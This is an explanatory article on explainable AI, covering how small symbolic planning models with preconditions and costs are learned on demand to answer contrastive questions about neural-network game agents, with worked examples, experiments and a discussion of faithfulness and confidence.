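# Small symbolic models learned on demand to answer questions about a neural network's behaviour

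## Why put questions to a neural network in symbols?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training tunes until the function performs some task well. People affected by a network's decisions ask about them in ordinary words, and the research field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to answer their questions. One method is to learn a *local symbolic model* only when someone asks a question. The model is a small set of rules, phrased in words the questioner already uses, that only have to hold near the situation the question is about.

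### One question and three ways to answer it

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) takes its running example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of platforms, ladders and traps. The character starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The *agent*, the system whose decisions people question, takes the character down to the lowest level, jumps over a skull, and only then goes for the key. Someone watching asks why it didn't go left at the bottom instead of jumping. Sreedharan and colleagues want to answer in one line that moving left fails there because the move requires that no skull be on the left, and there is one.

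No such line exists inside a neural network. For example, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained to play other Atari games. Each frame enters the network as an 80 by 80 grid of grey levels, or 6,400 numbers between 0 and 1. Four layers of filters transform the grid, a memory layer of 256 units combines the result with information from earlier frames, and a final layer outputs a score for each available action and an estimate of future reward. The outputs of the units at a given moment are the network's *activations*. Printing the memory layer's activations at the moment of a jump gives 256 decimals, none of them labelled "skull".

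Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use two vector spaces to describe the mismatch. The network's state lies in a space $E_m$ whose axes are things like pixels and activations, while people work in a space $E_h$ whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. Kim and colleagues expect any such function to be incomplete, since it may miss parts of the network's state and can't cover every concept people have.

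Even a perfect $g$ would answer only part of the viewer's question, because the question is about a move the agent did not make. The action scores show that "left" scored below "jump", but this only restates the decision. Predicting what would have happened if the agent had moved left requires the *agent's model*, which is whatever the agent uses to predict the effects and costs of its actions. It could be a simulator, a table or another learned network.

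The easiest response is to show raw material, such as a replay of the game in which the character walks left and dies. Sreedharan and colleagues object that the viewer has to watch the replay and may still not understand why the move was impossible at that moment.

The other common raw material is a *saliency map*, a heat map over the picture that marks the regions with most influence on the network's output. Greydanus and colleagues make theirs by blurring one small patch of the frame and measuring how far the action scores move:

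$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $I'$ is the same frame with a blur centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi$ is the list of action scores. Repeating this across the frame gives the map.

These maps do reveal things that watching the agent play does not. The Pong agent in the same study beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. The maps showed that during the set-up, the scores depended almost entirely on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against one fully predictable opponent.

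But a map is a poor answer to "why not left?". In the Montezuma scene, it would probably highlight the area around the skull, which is equally consistent with skulls killing on contact and with skulls being worth points. Because the formula squares the change in the scores, the map doesn't even show whether the skull raised or lowered the score for "left".

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a famous explanation of this kind. In Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, agents tend to dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Observers infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks left to right, once on their own and once together with the ball and paddle. If the explanation were right, the highlighted area should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't.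 This experiment covered only one agent in one game. Their survey of the literature is harder to dismiss. Among 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, and only three of these were backed by any further experimental evidence.

A person could instead learn the network's own representation. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a rather poor way for us to design our future". It does suit some people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that an engineer looking for a fault has already invested in the system and will put up with its internal terms. The person watching the game hasn't invested in the system and so has less reason to learn them.

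The remaining option is to build a small symbolic model and use it to answer the questions. Sreedharan and colleagues have the machine do both.

### A door and a key

A robot controlled by a neural network that takes in camera images has to get to the next room through a locked door. The key hangs on the far wall. The robot walks to the key, takes it, walks to the door, opens it and goes through. This sequence of actions is its *plan*. A person asks, "Why not go straight to the door?" This is a *contrastive question*, one of the form "why this and not that?", and the alternative the person has in mind is the *foil*.

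A *concept* is a yes-or-no property of a situation that a person has a word for. Five are enough here: at-key, at-door, has-key, door-open and in-next-room. They make up the *vocabulary*, the concepts available for questions and answers. The camera provides only pixels, so each concept needs a *grounding*, a link to the states or activations in which it counts as true. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues identify a concept with the set of states where it holds. Nobody could list every camera image in which the robot has the key, so the usual substitute is a *concept classifier*, which learns from examples with and without the key and then gives a yes or no for any new state.

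The rules themselves need a notation, and planning research has long had one. STRIPS describes a task by its concepts, its actions, a starting state, a goal and the cost of each action. A state is simply the list of concepts that are true at the time, and anything absent from the list is false. An action's *preconditions* are the concepts that must be true for the action to be possible. Its effects are two further lists, the concepts it makes true and the concepts it makes false. Here are the robot's actions, with invented costs:

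| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go-to-key | none | at-key | at-door | 4 |
| take-key | at-key | has-key | none | 1 |
| go-to-door | none | at-door | at-key | 4 |
| open-door | at-door, has-key | door-open | none | 1 |
| kick-door | at-door | door-open | none | 50 |
| go-through | at-door, door-open | in-next-room | at-door | 1 |

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a way of typing the same information into a computer:

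```
(:action open-door
  :precondition (and (at-door) (has-key))
  :effect (door-open))
```

An action $a$ is possible in a state $s$ when all its preconditions are on the list, or $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$. The new state is $(s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a)$, which removes what the action makes false and then adds what it makes true. The robot starts with an empty list. After go-to-key, take-key and go-to-door, the list is {has-key, at-door}, so open-door is possible. The whole plan has a total cost of 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11.

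The person's foil begins with go-to-door, which gives the state {at-door}. The next action, open-door, fails because it also requires has-key, and the robot doesn't have the key at that point. The explanation given to the person is this missing precondition. When several preconditions are missing, Sreedharan and colleagues report just one, citing findings from social science that people want explanations to be selective.

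Some foils are possible but have a high cost. Kicking the door in would get the robot through at a cost of 4 + 50 + 1 = 55, so the question is answered by comparing costs. In plain STRIPS each action has one fixed cost. Sreedharan and colleagues let the cost vary with the state, as it often does in games, so their answers take the form of an *abstract cost function*, a statement that an action costs at least a given amount whenever certain concepts hold. As an example, they add an attack move to Montezuma's Revenge. If a viewer proposes attacking the skull, the reply is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's entire plan costs 20.

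The table is a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate a more complex one, here the agent's model. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the original. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation names what produced the behaviour. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still give an unfaithful explanation. For example, the rule about the key might match the simulator in every trial, even though the network headed for the key only because its training had rewarded it for approaching shiny objects.

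The table is also *local*. It only has to be right about this room, so it doesn't matter if the doors down the corridor open with a push. A *global* model would have to cover those doors too. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) justifies local explanations on the grounds that an explanation can seldom be right everywhere unless it completely describes the original, and a complete description would be unreadable. However, an explanation that is faithful near one case is not guaranteed to be faithful further away. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers agents that learn by trial and reward, uses the terms slightly differently. There, a local explanation accounts for one choice of action, and a global one accounts for the agent's whole policy, its rule for choosing an action in any state.

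Finally, the explanation is *post hoc*, which means that a separate process constructs it after the decision is made. The alternative is an agent whose policy people can read directly, such as a decision tree. Among the works that Saulières lists under interpretable policies, 54 learn a readable policy from the start and 34 fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. Kim and colleagues argue for explaining the network after the fact because starting over with a readable policy takes a lot of resources when someone already has a network that works well.

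### Symbols for reasoning and symbols for communication

The robot's network can answer from this table without containing anything like it. People often conflate the claim that machines should reason in symbols, because intelligence needs them, with the claim that machines should communicate in symbols, because people need them. This is especially common under the label "neurosymbolic AI", which covers attempts to combine networks with explicit rules. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the two claims. They regard the one about reasoning as undecided, and they concede that systems which learn their own representations often outperform systems with representations designed by people. Only the claim about communication matters for answering the viewer's question.

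Neither claim implies the other. A planning program might derive nine hundred propositions to make its planning more efficient, name them p1 to p900, and reason over them without error. Its explanations would be about as useful to the viewer as the column of decimals. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect the abstractions a machine develops for itself to match human ones, so they ask for symbols that already mean something to the person. This doesn't require changing how the machine reaches its decisions.

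Sreedharan and colleagues argue for communicating in symbols because raw material puts a load on the listener. Pointing at one picture is easy, but conveying a sequence of decisions this way is much harder. In their book, they give the example of explaining why you took an earlier flight than the one someone expected, using only the relevant stretches of shared video. They also note that people coin words even for skills they mostly learn by doing, such as "pick and roll" in basketball.

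*Symbols as a Lingua Franca* is a position paper that asserts the load is heavy more than it measures it, so how heavy it is remains an empirical question. The paper says only that "perhaps" this load drove humans to evolve language. It proposes adding a symbolic channel to images, video and demonstrations, not replacing them, and these may well work better for tasks that nobody can put into words. Kambhampati and colleagues also wonder whether the distinction between reasoning and communication will last, since philosophers have long argued that the language people developed to talk to each other went on to shape how they think.

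### Where the idea came from

People have wanted to deal with machines in explicit statements since at least McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which proposed an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it things. Later programs learned the rules of action from experience. Carbonell and Gil's *Learning by experimentation* (1990) described a planner that added missing preconditions and effects to its rules whenever the world failed to behave as they predicted, and that ran experiments when several repairs would fit. The worked example in the chapter's 1987 technical report is making a telescope mirror, with rules such as that polishing requires a clean piece of glass. Gil's 1994 sequel, also called *Learning by Experimentation*, tested the approach on planning knowledge that was up to 50% incomplete. Those planners already worked in human terms, but opaque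 networks required two further methods. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) fits a small readable model around a single prediction. Concept activation vectors (Kim and colleagues, 2018) let a user define a concept by supplying examples and then look for it in a network's activations. Sreedharan and colleagues combined these ideas for sequences of actions in a 2020 preprint, which the International Conference on Learning Representations published in 2022. They kept the earlier planners' practice of ruling out a concept as a possible precondition once the action succeeds without it. They no longer aimed to learn every rule of the task, and unlike the earlier planners, they allowed for the vocabulary itself to be missing the concept that matters.

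## How does a system learn just enough to answer one question?

Filling in a whole table of actions, like the one for the robot and the door, takes many experiments, especially when there are many actions. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe how a system could do it. The system first assumes that every concept is a precondition of every action. It then tries the actions in many sampled states, and whenever an action succeeds, it removes the concepts that were false at the time from that action's preconditions. It finds the action's effects by comparing the concepts before and after. But a viewer who asks why the character didn't go left needs only one precondition of one action. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan and colleagues search for that precondition directly.

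### Running the foil

They write the agent's model as $\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, T, C \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T: S \times A \to S \cup \{\bot\}$ gives the state that follows an action, and $C: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the action's cost. $\bot$ is a failure state that the agent can't leave. The agent enters it if it tries something impossible or breaks a hard constraint such as a safety rule. So an explanation that an action "fails" sometimes means only that the agent isn't allowed to do it.

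The states need no internal structure. A state could be the entire contents of a games console's memory, with nothing in it marked as a skull or a ladder. The system only needs to be able to sample from the model by picking a state, trying an action and recording the result. The basic method assumes the task is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

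The agent has a plan $\pi$ that leads from a starting state $I$ to a goal, and the person proposes a foil $\pi_f$. Before learning any symbols, the system runs the foil in the agent's model. If some action leads to $\bot$, the system records the first such action, $a_{\text{fail}}$, and the state in which it failed, $s_{\text{fail}}$. It then looks for a missing precondition. If every action works but the foil never reaches the goal, the system adds an artificial last action that succeeds only in goal states. That action fails, and the system can explain its failure in the same way. If the foil reaches the goal but costs more than the plan, the system looks for an explanation in terms of costs. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the system can switch to it.

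By this point the system already knows whether the foil is worse. It needs the symbols only to tell the person why.

### What makes a local model correct

Let $\mathbb{C}(s)$ be the set of concepts that are true in state $s$, and let $\hat{S}$ be the region of states that matter for the question. A symbolic model is a *local symbolic approximation* of the agent's model if, for every state $s$ in $\hat{S}$ and every action $a$, it has a matching action $a^{\mathbb{C}}$ with

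$$a^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s)) = \mathbb{C}(T(s,a)) \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\mathcal{S}}(\mathbb{C}(s),a) = C(s,a)$$

where $C_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the symbolic model's cost function. The first equation compares two routes to the same place. One route translates the state into concepts and then applies the symbolic action. The other applies the real action and then translates the result. Both have to give the same list of concepts, and if the real action fails, the symbolic one must fail too. The second equation requires the costs to match. The definition also fixes the symbolic goal, which consists of the concepts that all goal states in the region share.

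This is a strict standard. Suppose two states in the region have exactly the same true concepts, but moving left works in one and fails in the other. The symbolic model has a single entry for both states and must be wrong about one of them, so no local symbolic approximation exists for that region and vocabulary.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that some vocabulary always works if the region and the set of actions are finite, but they do so by defining a new concept for every state. Each action then gets a separate rule for each state, and its precondition rules out the states where it fails. The resulting model is perfectly accurate, but a viewer would learn only which numbered states block an action, for example that moving left requires not being in state 4,117. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a correct model in words people use. To support that expectation, Sreedharan and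 colleagues rely on the record of STRIPS-like models in practical planning and on these models' similarity to the way people ordinarily explain behaviour.

A more useful result in the same appendix deals with preconditions that contain "or" and "not". The search described below assumes that a precondition is a list of concepts that must all be true, but real preconditions can be more complex. Any such formula can be rewritten as clauses joined by "and", and each clause can then serve as a concept. For example, if a door opens for anyone with a key or a crowbar, "has-key-or-crowbar" becomes one concept, which the system can compute from the two existing classifiers. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this creates no extra work for the user. The search could become much larger, however, because each concept can appear as it is, appear negated or be left out of a clause, so ten concepts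 give $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ possible clauses. In their experiments they added only the negation of each concept, which doubled the list.

The region $\hat{S}$ consists of states close to those on the plan or the foil. The system finds them with random walks, starting from a state on the plan or the foil and taking a set number of random actions. "Close" therefore means "reachable in a few steps", which suits a game better than comparing pictures, since a character one step from a skull looks almost identical to one touching it. But random walks don't cover a region evenly. A walk that starts at the bottom of the screen will seldom pick up the key, so rules that involve holding the key get less testing.

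### Finding the missing precondition

The search takes the failed action, the state where it failed, the vocabulary and a *sampling budget* $\ell$, the maximum number of states to try. It works as follows:

1. Make a list $H$ of all concepts that are false in $s_{\text{fail}}$.
2. Draw a nearby state $s$ by random walk.
3. Try $a_{\text{fail}}$ in $s$. If it fails, leave $H$ unchanged.
4. If it succeeds, replace $H$ with $H \cap \mathbb{C}(s)$, which strikes out every candidate that is false in $s$.
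5. If $H$ is now empty, stop and report that the vocabulary is missing a concept.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return any concept still in $H$.

The first step works because an action fails only if one of its preconditions is false, so a concept that was true at the time can't be the reason it failed. Step 4 is the earlier planners' rule of elimination. If the character walks left once without the key, holding the key is not a precondition of walking left. An action succeeding while a concept is true proves much less, since the concept may have been true by coincidence. The search ignores failures because an action can fail when a different precondition is false.

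Take the viewer's question about going left at the skull. Suppose four concepts in the vocabulary are false in the failing state: no-skull-on-left, has-key, beside-ladder and on-top-platform. The following samples are invented.

| Sample | Position of the character | True among the four | Does "left" work? | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top platform, beside the ladder | no-skull-on-left, beside-ladder, on-top-platform | yes | no-skull-on-left, beside-ladder, on-top-platform |
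| 2 | Hanging on the rope | no-skull-on-left | no | unchanged |
| 3 | Top platform, away from the ladder | no-skull-on-left, on-top-platform | yes | no-skull-on-left, on-top-platform |
| 4 | Lowest level, next to the skull | none | no | unchanged |
| 5 | Lowest level, past the skull | no-skull-on-left | yes | no-skull-on-left |

After five samples, only the right answer remains. Sreedharan and colleagues add in their book that if the vocabulary is known to be complete, the search can stop here before using its full budget, because at least one precondition must have been missing in the failing state.

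With a budget of four, the search would have ended with two candidates and could have returned either. The viewer might then have heard that the character can walk left only on the top platform. A larger budget wouldn't help if all the random walks stayed on that platform, so the variety of the samples matters as much as their number.

The search can also fail when a concept classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier wrongly detects a skull on the left in sample 5, the correct answer drops off the list and can't return. In Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues found that such errors sometimes left the list empty. For their tests, they therefore used a version that gives each candidate a probability, adjusts it after each successful sample and drops the candidate only when the probability falls below 0.01.

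### Explaining a higher cost

If the foil works but costs too much, there may be no single action to blame. The system could list the cost of every step, but the list would give no reason for any of the costs. Sreedharan and colleagues use the abstract cost function for this, and define it as a minimum:

$$C^{abs}_{\mathcal{S}}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a) = \min\{\,C_{\mathcal{S}}(s,a) : \{c_1,\dots,c_k\} \subseteq s\,\}$$

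The formula takes all the symbolic states $s$ in which the chosen concepts hold and gives the lowest cost of the action among them. This justifies the words "at least" in the explanation. Adding a concept leaves fewer states, so the minimum can go up or stay the same but can't go down. A longer list of concepts can therefore give a stronger statement, but it is harder to read.

The system wants the shortest explanation that still shows the foil to be worse than the plan. For a foil with actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$, it has to choose a set of concepts $\hat{\mathbb{C}}_i$ for each step, taken from the concepts that are true at that step, so as to

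$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\hat{\mathbb{C}}_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} C^{abs}_{\mathcal{S}}(\hat{\mathbb{C}}_i,a_i) > C(I,\pi)$$

where $C(I,\pi)$ is the cost of the plan.

Sreedharan and colleagues use a greedy search that starts by allowing one concept per step. At each step of the foil, it samples states to estimate the minimum cost under each available concept and picks the concept with the highest minimum. If the sum of these costs is greater than the plan's cost, the search stops. Otherwise, it allows two concepts per step and tries again, and so on. If the full vocabulary isn't enough, the system reports that a concept is missing.

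One example is the plan that costs 20 and the foil in which the character attacks the skull. Only the figures 20 and 500 in this example come from Sreedharan and colleagues.

| Step of the foil | Concept chosen | Lowest cost in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| climb-down | on-ladder | 4 |
| attack | skull-on-left | 500 |
| walk-left | on-lowest-level | 3 |
| climb-up | on-ladder | 5 |

At the attack step, on-lowest-level is also true, but its minimum cost is only 1, because in some samples the character stands on the lowest level and attacks empty air. With skull-on-left, the minimum cost of an attack in the samples is 500. The total is 4 + 500 + 3 + 5 = 512, which is more than 20, so one concept per step is enough. The viewer only needs to hear about the attack, since it alone costs more than the entire plan.

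Now suppose the game has a sword, and attacking a skull with it costs only 5. The minimum cost for skull-on-left falls to 5 and the total to 17, which is no longer enough to show that the foil is worse. The search then allows two concepts per step. Every sampled attack with both skull-on-left and no-sword costs at least 500, so the total rises to at least 512 again. The explanation becomes "attacking with a skull on the left and no sword costs at least 500".

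The greedy search doesn't always find the shortest explanation. In the first version of the example, the single concept skull-on-left would have been enough, but the search attached a concept to all four steps. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the search worked well enough in the cases they tested. They give its worst-case running time as proportional to the product of vocabulary size, foil length and sampling budget. That estimate leaves out the work of comparing combinations of concepts, which grows quickly. A state with 18 true concepts has 153 pairs and 816 triples.

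Too few samples make the stated minimum cost too high, never too low, because the search checks only the states it sampled and can miss the lowest cost in the region. If no sample included a sword, the viewer would get the false explanation that attacking with a skull on the left always costs at least 500.

### Tests in Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the precondition search on four foils in a deterministic version of Montezuma's Revenge. They represented each state by the game's memory, an array of 256 bytes. An action counted as a failure if it killed the character or left the character in the air and certain to die. To make the preconditions more varied, they added a kind of failure that isn't in the original game, in which an action has no effect, such as trying to walk left while on a ladder.

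| Screen | Foil | Expected missing precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move right instead of jumping right | not on the rope |
| 1 | Walk left over the edge instead of taking the ladder | not on the left ledge |
| 1 | Walk left instead of jumping over the skull | no skull on the left |
| 4 | Move down instead of waiting | no crab below |

For each screen, they wrote ten concepts they thought were relevant, and the negations brought the total to 20. Since either a concept or its negation is false in any state, each search started with about ten candidates. In all four cases, the search narrowed these down to the expected precondition within its 500-step budget. In the hardest case, it had eliminated all the wrong candidates after around 100 samples.

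The other test added hidden rules to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square. One game had a switch that the player turned on by stepping on it. In one variant of this game, the player couldn't push the box while the switch was off. In another, pushing cost 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on. A separate game had pink cells, and pushing the box from one of them cost 10 instead of 1.

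The vocabulary for Sokoban came from graduate students who didn't know the research. They played the games online and listed the concepts they thought mattered for particular actions. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for the switch game, and seven produced 38 for the game with pink cells. Sreedharan and colleagues kept 18 and 32 of these, mostly those that came up often enough in play to train a classifier, and again added the negations. They tried one foil for each variant, and the search found the expected rule every time. The cost searches could use up to 750 samples.

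The search therefore succeeded on all seven questions, five about preconditions and two about costs, but the conditions were favourable. Sreedharan and colleagues made the foils by playing the games, so they knew each answer in advance. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also made sure that the vocabulary included the concept that explained the failure. The Sokoban vocabulary is better evidence because outsiders supplied it and it still contained the switch and the pink cells. Every correct answer was a single concept or its negation. In the two cost questions, one concept was enough to determine the exact cost of a push, so the search did not need more than one concept per step. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the search finds rules that combine several concepts.

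All the samples came from the game simulators. The definition of an agent's model allows this, and it suits an agent that plans with a simulator. But many agents learn a neural network that predicts the effects of their actions, and Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test the method on such an agent. The only network agent they trained supplied saliency maps for comparison in a Sokoban user study.

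### Sampling from a learned network

A simulator follows the same rules everywhere, but a network trained on the agent's experience may be wrong about situations the agent seldom visited. Foils tend to lead into these situations because they consist of moves the agent chose not to make. If the network wrongly predicts that the character can walk through the skull, the search will reject the correct precondition.

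In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used an agent's learned model to answer questions about foils (actions the agent didn't take), although the answers were pictures. Their agent was a version of DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy on those predictions. They added a second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, that predicts an earlier state from a later state and the action that led to it. When a person asks why the agent didn't take a certain action, this network generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken it.

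Singh and colleagues tested these pictures on 70 people, using a game in which an agent has to make coffee from strange ingredients. Four agents trained in an unchanging environment, and then the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents ran into trouble. Participants watched a video and chose the cause from 16 combinations of object and event. Those who also saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. So a learned model can contain information that helps people understand an agent. The study doesn't show whether a rule in words would have helped more, because it compared the pictures only with no explanation.

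They also confirm that their reverse network may do badly on states far from the agent's usual experience, and that it depends on how well the agent and its forward model have trained. They add that learned models tend to forget facts about the world that the policy doesn't need.

A symbolic search could run on a learned model such as DreamerV3. DreamerV3 can turn its predicted states into images, which concept classifiers could then label. It also predicts whether an episode will continue, which might help detect a fatal move but not a move that has no effect. Singh and colleagues didn't try this combination, so it is unknown how often the search would find the right precondition in a learned model.

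### Chance, longer actions and hidden states

In an appendix, Sreedharan and colleagues propose ways to extend the method beyond deterministic, fully observable games, but they didn't test any of them. For tasks that involve chance, they suggest running the foil many times and explaining the worst or best result, or treating the most likely runs as a set of foils. They would leave the two searches unchanged, which seems too optimistic for preconditions. If a worn lock opened without the key one time in twenty, a single such success would rule out has-key as a precondition, even though the lock rarely opens without the key.

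Later work handles chance by learning the probability of each outcome. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot picking up an item. The robot must have an empty arm and a charged battery, and be in the same place as the item. If so, it picks up the item with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2 and achieves nothing with probability 0.1. The system first works out which preconditions and outcomes are possible, then estimates the probabilities from how often each outcome occurs in repeated trials.

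These preconditions still have to be lists of concepts joined by "and". *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. In its example, a rule applies when a cleaning robot has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger, and the room then ends up clean three times out of four. The method groups starting states by the outcomes that followed and estimates how likely each outcome is within a group. With the worn lock, opening without the key would become an unlikely outcome, and the key would stay in the rules.

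Both methods also cover longer actions, such as what people call "cleaning the kitchen", which the robot's controller carries out as thousands of small movements. Sreedharan and colleagues had suggested learning such actions from examples, as with concepts, and then searching for their preconditions. Verma and colleagues start from the names of the commands the agent accepts. Bramblett and colleagues use no such list and discover what the agent can achieve by watching how the concepts change as it acts. They tested their method on several kinds of agent, including some built on language models and some on models that process both images and text.

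However, both methods were designed to describe everything the agent can do rather than to answer a single question, so they require work that the search for one precondition avoids. Their rules also cover the agent's own planning as well as the world. If the agent often gives up halfway through cleaning the kitchen, the rule about cleaning the kitchen will include that, whereas a rule about one step to the left in Montezuma's Revenge only covers what the step does. Both methods still need a ready-made vocabulary and an environment in which the relevant facts are fully visible.

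Hidden facts are harder to handle. Sreedharan and colleagues propose defining concepts over the agent's observation history instead of its current state. For example, "the guard has already left" may be true even if nothing on the screen currently shows it. Once such a concept is part of the symbolic state, the rest of the method could work as before, except that the search would have to keep track of the history.

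*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) takes a different approach to hidden facts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision task that combines chance with facts the agent can't see. In the paper's example, an agent searches a grid for a target whose position neither it nor the user knows, and the user suggests another path. The user's path scores better than the agent's policy when the target is in one particular cell, but across all possible positions the policy finds the target about twice as often. The user receives this comparison as the explanation. A missing precondition couldn't have explained the choice, because the user's path was possible and was worse only on average.

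## What is the learned model true of, and how sure can the system be?

The rule that moving left requires no skull on the left could be a claim about the game, where touching a skull kills the character. It could also be about the agent's model, which may predict that death whether or not it would happen in the game. Or it could be about the agent's decision, claiming that the agent jumped because the skull was in the way. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true.

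The search for a missing precondition samples only from the agent's model, so its results are evidence about that model. To draw conclusions about the agent's decisions, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that its decision-making is sound for its model, roughly that the agent behaves only in ways that fit what the model predicts. Their tests couldn't check this assumption. The game simulator stood in for the agent's model, so the model and the game could not differ. They also produced the Sokoban plans by playing the game themselves, so those plans didn't come from an agent's decisions.

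### The game, the agent's model and the decision

The disagreement can be large with learned models. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that plans with a neural network trained to predict future rewards, the value of situations and the agent's own choices. They trained 20 to 30 copies of the agent on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. From each sampled state, they ran every possible sequence of four or eight actions in both the learned model and the real task, and compared the total rewards. The model's errors were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose, and foils are usually sequences of this kind.

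He and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward, so their results don't give an error rate for preconditions. But they also had MuZero plan without its usual bias towards familiar moves, and planning failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. Random walks also lack this bias, so a precondition search on this model would draw many of its samples from the regions where the model is least reliable.

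An agent can play a game well even if its learned model of the game is poor. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the learned models of five agents separately from the agents and found that the models were clearly weaker than the agents' play. This gap was widespread across a benchmark of 26 Atari games. An agent's skill therefore does not guarantee that a rule learned from its model is true of the game.

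Even a perfect model can lead to a wrong conclusion about why the agent made a decision. Suppose an agent learned to jump whenever the character reaches a certain spot on the lowest level, because jumping there always paid off in training. The agent has an accurate simulator but doesn't use it at that spot. The search correctly finds that moving left fails when a skull is on the left, and the viewer concludes that the agent jumped to avoid the skull. If someone then deletes the skull, the viewer will expect the character to walk, but it will still jump.

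Something similar happens in Pong, where the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to where the ball is. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A symbolic model of the game would contain the true rule that the paddle must be level with the ball to return a shot. Someone who took this rule as the agent's reason for moving its paddle would be surprised when the agent missed easy shots against an opponent that moved differently.

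This problem can also affect agents that plan. MuZero divides its planning effort partly according to the probability its policy network assigns to each move, so it may spend little or no effort on an unlikely move. Running the foil in MuZero's model could then produce a prediction that MuZero never made when it was choosing its move.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, use two terms from the AI researcher Pat Langley. A *preference account* explains why one plan is better than another, and a *process account* explains how the agent arrived at its decision. If the agent doesn't reason soundly over its model, a rule learned from the model can support only a preference account. They say that sound reasoning is hard to guarantee for current learned agents, and that people who take the rule as a process account may form false beliefs about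 how well the agent reasons. One check they suggest is to change the concept named in the explanation and see whether the agent acts differently.

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that an explanation must give genuine insight into why an agent acted, not just a plausible account constructed afterwards. He wants agents to make their decisions in transparent ways from the start. This standard is right for someone who needs to predict what the agent will do next, but too strict for someone choosing between two plans. A person who wants to send the character left needs to know that it would die, even if the agent jumped out of habit. Sreedharan and colleagues make a similar point about people and agents who work on a plan together. However, "Why didn't it go left?" sounds like a question about the agent's reasons, so a preference account needs to be labelled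 as a comparison of plans.

### How the evidence adds up

A learned rule is uncertain even as a claim about the agent's model, because a concept can survive the search by coincidence. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that the search would find the exact rule with unlimited samples, but that samples are limited in practice. They therefore give each rule an *explanatory confidence*, the probability, given the samples seen, that the rule is true of the agent's model.

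Let $q$ be the current probability that a concept is *not* a precondition of the action, and let $p$ be the concept's frequency, the share of all sampled states in which it is true. Now the system samples a state where the action succeeds and the concept is true. If the concept is a precondition, it had to be true there, so the probability of this observation is 1. If it isn't, the probability is only $p$. This second figure depends on an assumption that concepts with no bearing on the action are as common in states where the action works as in states generally. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that the concept is not a precondition:

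$$q' = \frac{pq}{pq + 1 - q}$$

The explanatory confidence is $1 - q'$. Each such success multiplies the odds that the concept is a precondition by $1/p$. The table starts from even odds, $q = 0.5$.

| Frequency of the concept | Confidence after 1 success | After 2 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
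| 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

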